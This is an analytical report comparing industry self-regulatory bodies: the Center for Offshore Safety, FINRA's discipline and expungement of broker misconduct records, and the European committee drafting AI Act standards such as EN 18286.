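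The commission wanted the institute to have INPO's main features, including strong support from chief executives, inspectors on loan from other companies, and audit scores that went to boards of directors and insurers. The institute would start with the riskiest offshore operations because there were too many to inspect at once. The commission also considered it essential that the institute operate separately from API, because API's record of opposing safety regulation would destroy the institute's credibility.

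The safety model used by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might not transfer to offshore drilling. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while drillers move between locations and keep adopting new technology. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, accepted INPO's principles of sharing good practice and assessing competence, but appeared to doubt that all of its methods would suit drilling. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want competitors' staff to see confidential technology during inspections. Companies would also need assurance that co-operating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

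### The Center for Offshore Safety

The Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry founded in 2011, is part of API despite the commission's warning. API's *Offshore safety* lists the Center among API's services and describes its work as focused on Recommended Practice 75, API's own safety-management standard. The Center collects incident data, shares lessons and publishes guidance, but the inspections and published results put far less pressure on its members than INPO's annual grades do.

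The good results in its first annual report are weak evidence of safety because they cover only one year. *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), published by API, reports that in 2013 members had no deaths, no losses of well control and no spills of 10,000 gallons or more in the Gulf. They completed 96% of critical maintenance and testing on schedule, and all eligible members went through their safety-management audits, which federal rules already required. Offshore Energy's *API* adds that members reported the data voluntarily and had worked about 42 million hours in the deepwater Gulf. If the underlying risk were three deaths per 100 million hours, members working that many hours would have a year without any deaths more than a quarter of the time by luck.

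The Center's later data have serious gaps. The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy credits the Center with strengthening companies' safety systems and spreading good practice, but finds its figures less complete than the regulator's. From 2020 to 2024 the Center counted three of the twelve occupational deaths in federal waters. It reported none for 2024, although one worker died during an operation for a member.

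At least six of the twelve deaths occurred at facilities run by companies outside the Center, which is a simpler explanation for most of the missing ones. The Center's members accounted for 78% of the hours worked in 2024, so they may well have had a lower death rate than non-members. But four of those six died in one crash on a helicopter deck, and without it the difference would be small. Safer companies may also be more likely to join. The figures therefore do not show that the Center has reduced deaths.

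Other assessments of offshore safety since Macondo also differ. *Results, Not Excuses*, by the offshore regulator BSEE, ranked the industry's injury and illness record in 2019 second only to nuclear power among high-hazard industries. As with the chemical industry's figures, however, low injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. BP reported that its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, a period in which an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, called API's approach to safety management outdated and the rules adopted after Macondo inadequate.

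### Why the two bodies differ

Oil companies depend less on each other's safety than nuclear utilities do. The Three Mile Island accident helped stop the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades. After the Macondo blowout, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, but offshore oil production was at record levels by 2018 and 2019. An oil company can also drill elsewhere, and motorists cannot easily stop buying fuel.

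**Number and similarity of firms.** INPO could gather all of its members' chief executives in one room. The offshore industry includes many small operators as well as the oil majors, and contractors do much of the dangerous work. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that only two drilling contractors belong to the Center. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed nine of the eleven people who died, is not a member. Fragmentation does not rule out an effective safety body, since nuclear utilities also kept to themselves before 1979, but those utilities had much more in common than offshore companies do.

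In 1979 most utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by showing their plants to each other. Oil companies compete for drilling rights and guard what they know about geology and equipment. Competition is a better reason to withhold designs than to withhold accident reports, and even Tillerson told the commission that safety was not proprietary.

Nuclear utilities own an insurer that sees their INPO grades and expects them to be members. The Center has no comparable leverage over drillers, many of whom evidently get insurance without joining. At the time of the spill, federal law generally capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up costs. Proposals for a much higher cap stalled in Congress because small operators feared they could not afford the premiums.

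The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at each nuclear plant and can order a plant to close. The offshore regulator can also stop dangerous work, but companies can drill without joining the Center for Offshore Safety. The Deepwater Horizon commission's idea of tying membership to drilling rights would have given its proposed safety institute some of the leverage that INPO gets from insurance. It would also have brought in the companies that most needed supervision, which a voluntary body tends to miss.

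INPO now faces some of the same difficulties. Dozens of new companies, many with Silicon Valley founders, want to build reactors with unfamiliar designs, and most have never built one. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one belonged to INPO's supplier programme in April 2026, Camacho reports. One of the others, Oklo, hoped to join that year, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Some developers also worry about their intellectual property, and INPO is negotiating confidentiality agreements with them, Place told Gallier.

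The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's. That may be true of the existing plants, although INPO's reviews did not prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse. But it is a poor reason to reduce oversight of companies that have not joined INPO, because the least experienced operators could then receive the least scrutiny.

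## FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation funded by its members. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the American public to be a member, so FINRA can put a brokerage firm out of business by expelling it. INPO has less power over reactors, because it can give a badly run one the worst possible grade but only the federal nuclear regulator can shut it down. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

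### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

When Congress created the SEC in 1934, stock exchanges already disciplined their own members. Thousands of other dealers traded "over the counter", mostly by telephone, and belonged to no exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision, and in 1939 they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Joining was voluntary, but staying out was expensive because the Act allowed members to refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other. The SEC supervised the remaining outsiders itself from the mid-1960s until 1983, when Congress made membership compulsory.

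The NASD also ran Nasdaq, a market on which its members dealt. Dealers there quoted shares in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded companies, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. The gap between the buying and selling prices of those shares was therefore at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost at least $250 to the dealers, when the loss could have been $125. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the biggest companies began to use odd eighths.

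The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police its members and made it spend $100 million on better supervision. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. This is close to a textbook case of capture, although government oversight eventually worked. It took two outsiders with access to price data to prompt the government to act, much as the government's inventory of toxic releases let economists check on Responsible Care.

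The NASD then separated its regulatory arm from Nasdaq and sold the market. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms, and the combined body took the name FINRA. It oversees roughly 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers.

### Who pays and who decides

FINRA takes in more than $1 billion a year, mostly through a charge on each firm's revenue, fees for registering brokers and a small levy on share sales. In recent years fines have usually brought in less than a tenth of the total. FINRA's policy is to ignore fines when it sets staff pay, so that staff have no financial reason to fine firms. Unlike Gujarat's factories, which could switch to more lenient auditors, FINRA's members cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, but they can try to influence FINRA.

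Member firms elect seven of the governors on FINRA's board, three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors develop conflicts of interest. For example, someone who left a brokerage firm a few years ago can count as a public governor.

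To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Minor changes can take effect on filing, though the SEC may suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. The CPSC has no such power over the ASTM committee that writes the dresser standard.

Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement in which the firm neither admits nor denies the findings. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions April 2026* (2026) reports, for example, that Velocity Capital, a New York firm, accepted a $125,000 fine for failings that included poor supervision of its brokers' outside business. A firm that contests the charges goes before a hearing panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. It can then appeal to a FINRA committee that can increase or reduce the penalty, as FINRA's *National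 Adjudicatory Council* explains. Further appeals go to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court.

### How many brokers have a record

FINRA makes firms report customer complaints, disciplinary findings and dismissals for misconduct, and it publishes much of this on its free website, BrokerCheck. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to study everyone on the register at any time from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people, all of whom they call financial advisers. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%.

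Misconduct here covers customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, as well as regulatory and criminal findings. The 7% therefore includes some innocent people whose firms settled because it was cheaper than fighting. It also leaves out people whose customers never noticed a loss or never complained.

Roughly a third of the advisers with a misconduct record had offended more than once. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), an earlier version of the study, found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, so about 72 of every 100 offenders remained in the business. A bad record was only a modest handicap in finding work, since only about half of the advisers who left a firm with a clean record joined another within a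 year.

Firms with many offenders survived alongside firms with hardly any. Misconduct was most common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with elderly, less educated or wealthier populations. Egan and colleagues think some firms in effect specialise in misconduct and look for customers who will not check a broker's record. BrokerCheck does little to help customers who do not know it exists.

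These results are awkward for a regulator that can bar a broker for life. FINRA's own economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, had found in 2015 that the fifth of brokers predicted to be riskiest from their records accounted for more than 55% of the cases of harm. But the figures cannot show whether the SEC would do better than FINRA, and a more diligent regulator might have uncovered more misconduct and so reported a higher rate.

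FINRA responded to the evidence about repeat offenders with a rule that, since 2022, has let it classify firms with bad histories as "restricted" and make them set money aside for claims. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, an article about a proposal to copy the model, reports that FINRA restricted no firms in the first year, while SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities lawyers, identified at least 13 candidates from public records. A slow start was predictable, because the rule gives a firm one chance to get rid of risky brokers before the restriction applies. Even so, the absence of any restrictions that year suggests that FINRA was using the power very cautiously.

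### Erasing complaints

Expungement removes a complaint from a broker's public record. The broker asks FINRA's arbitrators to approve the removal, then asks a court to confirm their decision. The process exists because firms must report complaints before anyone has established whether they are true. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 expungement requests between 2007 and 2016, equal to about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms made. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits, which erased 4,575 allegations.

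The way the parties choose arbitrators may help explain this high rate. In a typical case with one arbitrator, FINRA's computer draws a random list of ten names. Each side can strike up to four and ranks the rest. A customer who has already settled has little reason to study the names or attend the hearing, so the broker may in practice choose the arbitrator alone.

Brokers who had complaints erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct afterwards. If most of those complaints had been baseless, these brokers should have behaved about as well as others. Brokers whose requests failed were even more likely to engage in new misconduct, according to the abstract of an earlier version of *Deleting misconduct*. The arbitrators could apparently tell stronger requests from weaker ones, but their standard for granting them was very low.

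Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether erasing a complaint changes what a broker does next. They used an instrumental variable, the method that economists applied to Responsible Care. Because the list of ten is random, some brokers draw arbitrators who have granted most earlier requests. The researchers measured the leniency of the whole list rather than that of the arbitrator eventually chosen, because a careful broker can influence the choice. Among brokers whose result depended on which list they drew, those who won had 0.31 more later years with an allegation of misconduct than those who lost. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm.

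The 0.31 is weaker evidence of bad behaviour than it looks, because it includes later allegations that the brokers also got erased, and these seem to drive the result. A broker who has learned that the procedure works will probably use it again, whether or not the next complaint is true. But there is good reason to expect some real increase in misconduct, because FINRA punishes repeat offenders more heavily and an erased complaint no longer counts as a first offence.

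The practice seems to have grown towards the end of the decade. *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records* (Welsch, 2021) reports a count by investors' lawyers in which successful requests rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018. The lawyers evidently counted a narrower group of cases than Honigsberg and Jacob, whose total averages more than 450 a year, so the trend matters more than the numbers. In 2023 FINRA tightened the procedure and, as in Gujarat, took the choice of judge away from the party with the most at stake. If a broker brings a request separately from a customer's claim, a computer now picks three experienced arbitrators, who must agree unanimously, and state regulators may oppose the request.

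### The case for FINRA

The best argument for FINRA is that it pays for far more inspection than Congress has been willing to fund. Investment advisers, who manage clients' money for a fee, are a rough comparison because they have no self-regulatory organisation and the larger ones answer directly to the SEC. In 2011 the SEC's staff reported that the agency had examined about 9% of the advisers it oversees in the previous year, a rate of one visit every eleven years for the average firm. The rate later rose to about 15%. FINRA and the SEC together were examining about half of all brokerage firms each year.

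Inspections do not necessarily reduce misconduct, however, and nobody has shown that brokers' customers lose less to it than advisers' customers do. The comparison would be hard to make because brokers and advisers sell different services and many people are registered as both. As with INPO, there is also no comparison group within the brokerage business. The non-member brokers that the SEC supervised before 1983 were mostly small and untypical.

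FINRA is much more open about its members' failures than INPO. BrokerCheck had about 263,000 visitors in one month of 2018, according to an estimate that Honigsberg and Jacob cite. Employers consult it before hiring, and regulators use the same records to decide which firms to inspect. FINRA can publish unproved complaints partly because the courts protect it from lawsuits. InvestmentNews' *Federal court blocks advisor's direct lawsuit against FINRA over BrokerCheck complaints* reports that a judge dismissed one adviser's suit, relying on a long line of cases holding that nobody can sue FINRA for doing its regulatory job.

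Even FINRA's opponents at the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which litigates against federal agencies, accept that it punishes hundreds of firms and brokers a year. In July 2026 the online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 for failing to check properly that its customers' share orders got good prices, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

It is doubtful that such sums deter large firms. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that the fines are too low and that some big brokers find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine, which was about 3% of the company's revenue for the year. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it, and whistleblowers have said that it does little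 about problem brokers at the biggest firms. Low fines are consistent with that accusation, but government agencies also settle for sums that large companies can easily afford.

### Alpine Securities and private power

In 2018 Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City firm that dealt mainly in very cheap shares, replaced its $100 annual account fee with a $5,000 monthly fee. FINRA filed a complaint the following year, accusing the firm of misappropriating more than $54.5 million, according to Carlton Fields' *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine’s Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and traded without permission. The panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the practices.

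Alpine's appeal within FINRA suspended the expulsion, and in October 2022 the firm sued to have FINRA's powers declared unconstitutional. FINRA opened a second, faster case in April 2023, alleging that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and charged over $4 million in unreasonable fees. Under the fast procedure, FINRA could expel the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

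In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private body help a government agency only if the agency keeps the final say. The SEC could have reversed the expulsion later, but by then Alpine would have lost its customers and might have had no business to reopen. The judges therefore thought Alpine would probably win on this point. They let FINRA's expedited case continue because having to answer charges did not do Alpine the same irreparable harm.

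The decision depends heavily on membership being compulsory. A chemical company can leave its trade association and keep making chemicals, but a broker outside FINRA cannot legally serve the public. The power to expel members is therefore FINRA's main means of enforcing its rules, but it is also the main reason FINRA is constitutionally vulnerable.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's further appeal on 2 June 2025. The Trump administration had opposed the appeal, arguing that this was the wrong case for deciding the question. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers* says this suggests the administration is waiting for a better one. On the same day, FINRA filed a rule change that went further than the court had required. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), most expulsions, whether expedited or not, now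 take effect only after the SEC has finished its review or the firm has missed the 30-day deadline for requesting one. There is no delay for a firm that never defended itself before FINRA, and a lifetime bar on an individual broker still takes effect immediately.

Letting a firm stay open while the SEC reviews its expulsion protects the firm if the expulsion was a mistake. But it may harm customers, because the review can take years and the firm may have misused their money. Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, waited four years for the SEC's first decision on his appeal, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026).

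In March 2025 FINRA's appeal committee expelled Alpine, upholding many of the findings in the original case, including that the firm had taken customers' assets, according to FINRA's *Department of Enforcement vs. Alpine Securities Corporation* (2025). Alpine appealed to the SEC. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed its constitutional lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private body, so the president need not appoint its officers, and that it is subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports. Alpine had also claimed a right to a jury trial, but Howell said only an appeals court could hear that claim. Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

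The jury question may be the more serious threat. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people the SEC seeks to fine for fraud are entitled to a jury, and brokers now ask why FINRA's fines should be different. Eric Smith, who owns a financial firm, raised this question before the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in 2026. Most of the panel thought his rights had probably been violated, his lawyers say in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA* (2026). He still lost, because he had not first raised it with the SEC. In July the court refused to rehear the case. In October, according to Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026), another petition asked the Supreme Court to rule that raising such objections with the SEC first is futile.

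The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that the Constitution should bind FINRA if it wields government power, and that the SEC should supervise it far more closely if it is private. Howell correctly answers that the SEC has the last word, but the SEC's commissioners usually know nothing of an investigation while it is under way, and most cases settle before they could learn of it. Closer supervision would meet the objection, but it would require the public money and staff that Congress avoided committing when it left the work to the industry.

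### What other bodies could copy

An industry body could adopt much of FINRA's design without waiting for Congress. It could give outsiders a majority on its board, charge dues that do not depend on a member's results, publish disciplinary decisions and assign adjudicators at random. Its members could sign contracts that let it inspect and fine them.

Brokerage firms could not make membership compulsory by contract, and a firm that dislikes its fine can resign from a voluntary body. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its members through the utilities' shared insurer, which expects its customers to belong. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, at first relied on discounts reserved for members. It needed authorization under the Maloney Act to do this, because such an agreement would otherwise have risked an antitrust suit.

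A public register of members' failures would still be worth copying, because nobody could have counted the repeat offenders or the erased complaints without BrokerCheck. A private body would lack FINRA's protection from lawsuits, so it might publish only what it could prove. It would also depend on what members chose to tell it, as the Center for Offshore Safety does, whereas FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to hand over information.

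## European standards for the AI Act

The committee that writes the European Union's AI standards does not publish its members' names, whereas FINRA publishes the disciplinary records of individual brokers. The committee's standards will fill in the details of the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps to run a power grid.

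Under the Act, the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, let people oversee it and make it accurate and secure. These requirements are general. For example, the risk that remains after the provider's precautions must be "acceptable" and the training data must be sufficiently representative, but the Act gives no figure for either. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them gets a presumption of conformity. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without a notified body like the one that approved PIP's implants, so often nobody outside the company will check whether it has interpreted a vague requirement too leniently.

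### How JTC 21 drafts and votes

On 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The standards were meant to help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Writing them involves broad policy choices as well as technical ones, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission left out ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act.

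Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for the standards. Experts in its five working groups propose and debate text until the group's convenor judges that they broadly agree. At this stage they speak for themselves and their employers. The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, in which larger countries have more weight. As at ISO, each body settles its position at home before voting. Trade unions and consumer groups can join the debate in the working groups, but their European organisations have no vote on the finished draft.

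Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems that would prevent the Commission from accepting a draft, but do not write any of it. The Commission told the Ombudsman that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. After the formal vote, the Commission decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after a citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it. On paper, this is a strong public safeguard. The Commission can refuse a standard that falls short of the law, whereas the American product safety agency has to accept a private standard that "adequately" reduces a risk.

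### Counting the participants

The best public count of who takes part comes from *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group critical of corporate lobbying. The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 on their profiles, then added others named in colleagues' posts and a few found through conference pages. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

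The list is incomplete, since the Commission told the group that more than 200 experts had registered. If the number was 200, the researchers missed 57 people. The share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for one and 68% if they all did. The group saw no reason to think the people it missed were different from those it found. But consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and civil servants mostly do not, so 55% may be somewhat too high.

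The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was still the majority and called this natural for highly technical work. Thirteen months later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire the committee had launched in March 2025.

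The two accounts may describe mostly the same people. Only 54 of the 143 people on Corporate Europe Observatory's list worked directly for a company that was not a consultancy, so anyone who counts consultants as independent could call the same list 62% non-corporate. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and outsiders cannot check how it classified consultants. CEN and CENELEC do not make consultants declare their clients publicly. Under ANSI's rules, a consultant sponsored by a company would normally count as that company's.

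Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of influence. Nearly a quarter of the company employees came from American firms, which is about 13 people, or 9% of the whole list. Microsoft and IBM had four each. Those numbers are far from a majority, but very few members do the drafting. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. A company with two good drafters among those five would have more influence than one with ten employees who only followed the work.

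### Accounts from inside the committee

Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that multinationals commonly send experts through several national bodies at once. One anonymous participant described people from seven countries making very similar points, who all turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw experts from one company defend each other's comments while sitting in different national delegations. The tactic is most useful in larger countries, such as Germany and France, because their votes count for more.

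Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three of the national delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed, but one expert said that a delegate can support a position half-heartedly or ask a clarifying question at just the right moment. Microsoft also hosted the February 2024 plenary meeting at its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the host country chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting after Dublin. The hosting and sponsorship are stronger evidence that the companies had access than that they changed any standard.

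Preparation probably matters more. Drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant. A company that already has an internal policy on, say, testing for bias can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the standard stays to that draft, the less the company has to change. An expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said collecting her members' comments while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

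The EU does pay for some of this work. Four organisations representing small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers together receive about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards. The ETUC's share is €366,000, which has to cover every subject from machinery to AI.

These organisations take an active part in the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and so judges when that group has reached consensus. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, whose newsletter has about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body, because ongoing projects are confidential.

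A campaign group made most of the insiders' complaints public, and several of the insiders were anonymous. The complaints are still fairly credible because they are consistent with each other and because Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chairman, accepted part of the criticism. He said large corporations typically have more resources even when non-profit groups mobilise everything they can. But the complaints are mainly about opportunities for influence, and whether companies got what they wanted depends on the text of the standards.

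### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one of its working groups. The Commission answered in August that it did not hold them. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should be able to see who drafts them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests, in line with the Commission's rules for its own expert groups.

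Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September 2025. She was sceptical of the Commission's earlier statement that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. EU judges had ruled that the Commission plays a central role in the system and must monitor the work in detail.

In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the results, but said the private bodies were responsible for the drafting. A standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, so the Commission argued that the drafts and minutes are not law and the public has no special claim to them. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies' code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from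 outside the official minutes.

The Commission also said it would not apply its expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason to reject the rule on conflicts, but not to keep the names secret. ANSI's disclosure rule has not stopped industry experts from joining American committees. It is also hard to see how a list of names would reduce sales of a standard.

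The Ombudsman thought the Commission had clarified its own role in its reply but had left the question of transparency open. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out in April 2026 that the judges had ordered access to finished standards without deciding about minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman's staff arranged to ask Commission officials what legal means they had to demand more openness.

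The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished texts was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

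The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to follow her suggestions. Her decision also covered only the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit. The dispute over JTC 21's balance therefore remains largely unresolved.

### The first standard, EN 18286

The committee's first standard for the Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to conform to Article 17 of the Act. DIN (2026) sells the German edition from €149.80.

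Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, and EN 18286 sets out how to define, implement and maintain one. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for instance, needs written procedures for designing the software, testing it before and after release, managing the training data and controlling risks. It must also monitor how the software performs once customers use it, report serious incidents to the authorities, keep records and specify which managers are responsible for what. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that the standard is meant for any sector, so the same text must suit both a bank and a maker of surgical robots.

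Suppose the company's tests show that the software wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 8% of qualified men. A good quality management system should ensure that somebody notices the gap, investigates it and records what the company did. But the system does not determine whether a gap of four percentage points is too wide. Other standards in the series may cover bias, data and accuracy in more detail, but in early December 2026 EN 18286 was the only one the Official Journal had cited for the Act. A provider can therefore have the presumption of conformity for its procedures but not for the software itself. The evidence that such procedures reduce harm is mixed, as it is for the ISO certificates for quality, safety and the environment.

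Companies could already get a certificate for a different AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The Commission examined it and ruled that it did not meet Article 17, partly because of its scope. Hallensleben explained that ISO/IEC 42001 is about an organisation and its processes, while the Act is about products.

The more important difference is that "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 mainly means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose it would cost the software company €500,000 to stop rejecting so many qualified women, and it expects to lose only €200,000 in lawsuits and sales if it does nothing. A company that considered only its own risk would leave the software alone. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require companies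 to assess the effects on individuals and society, but it gives them more freedom than the Act does to weigh those effects against their own objectives.

American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard, according to an expert who sat on both committees. A Microsoft employee who had edited the text at ISO was also the editor of the corresponding project at JTC 21. The companies had a legitimate reason to want one worldwide standard, since a firm that has built its procedures around ISO/IEC 42001 may now have to rework them for Europe. After a long argument, JTC 21's members agreed to review the text line by line and keep only what suited the Act.

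In the best-documented dispute on the committee, then, the largest companies did not get the standard they wanted. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, a consumer group that had worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, welcomed it as a stronger safeguard for consumers. ANEC has some interest in showing that its participation was worthwhile, but it would be unlikely to praise a text it thought industry had captured. The Commission's opposition probably helped too, because a standard it refused to cite would have been of little use to anyone.

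JTC 21 can still base other standards on international ones. In late 2024, more than a third of its projects were highly similar to texts from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the two bodies' joint AI committee. European consumer and union groups have no automatic right to attend that committee, which has already made many of the choices in a text by the time JTC 21 starts from it.

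### Why the high-risk duties were postponed

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had wanted the whole set of standards in 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. As August 2026 approached, CEN and CENELEC had only just published EN 18286, and the Commission had not yet cited it in the Official Journal.

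The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals cite late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the duties stayed the same.

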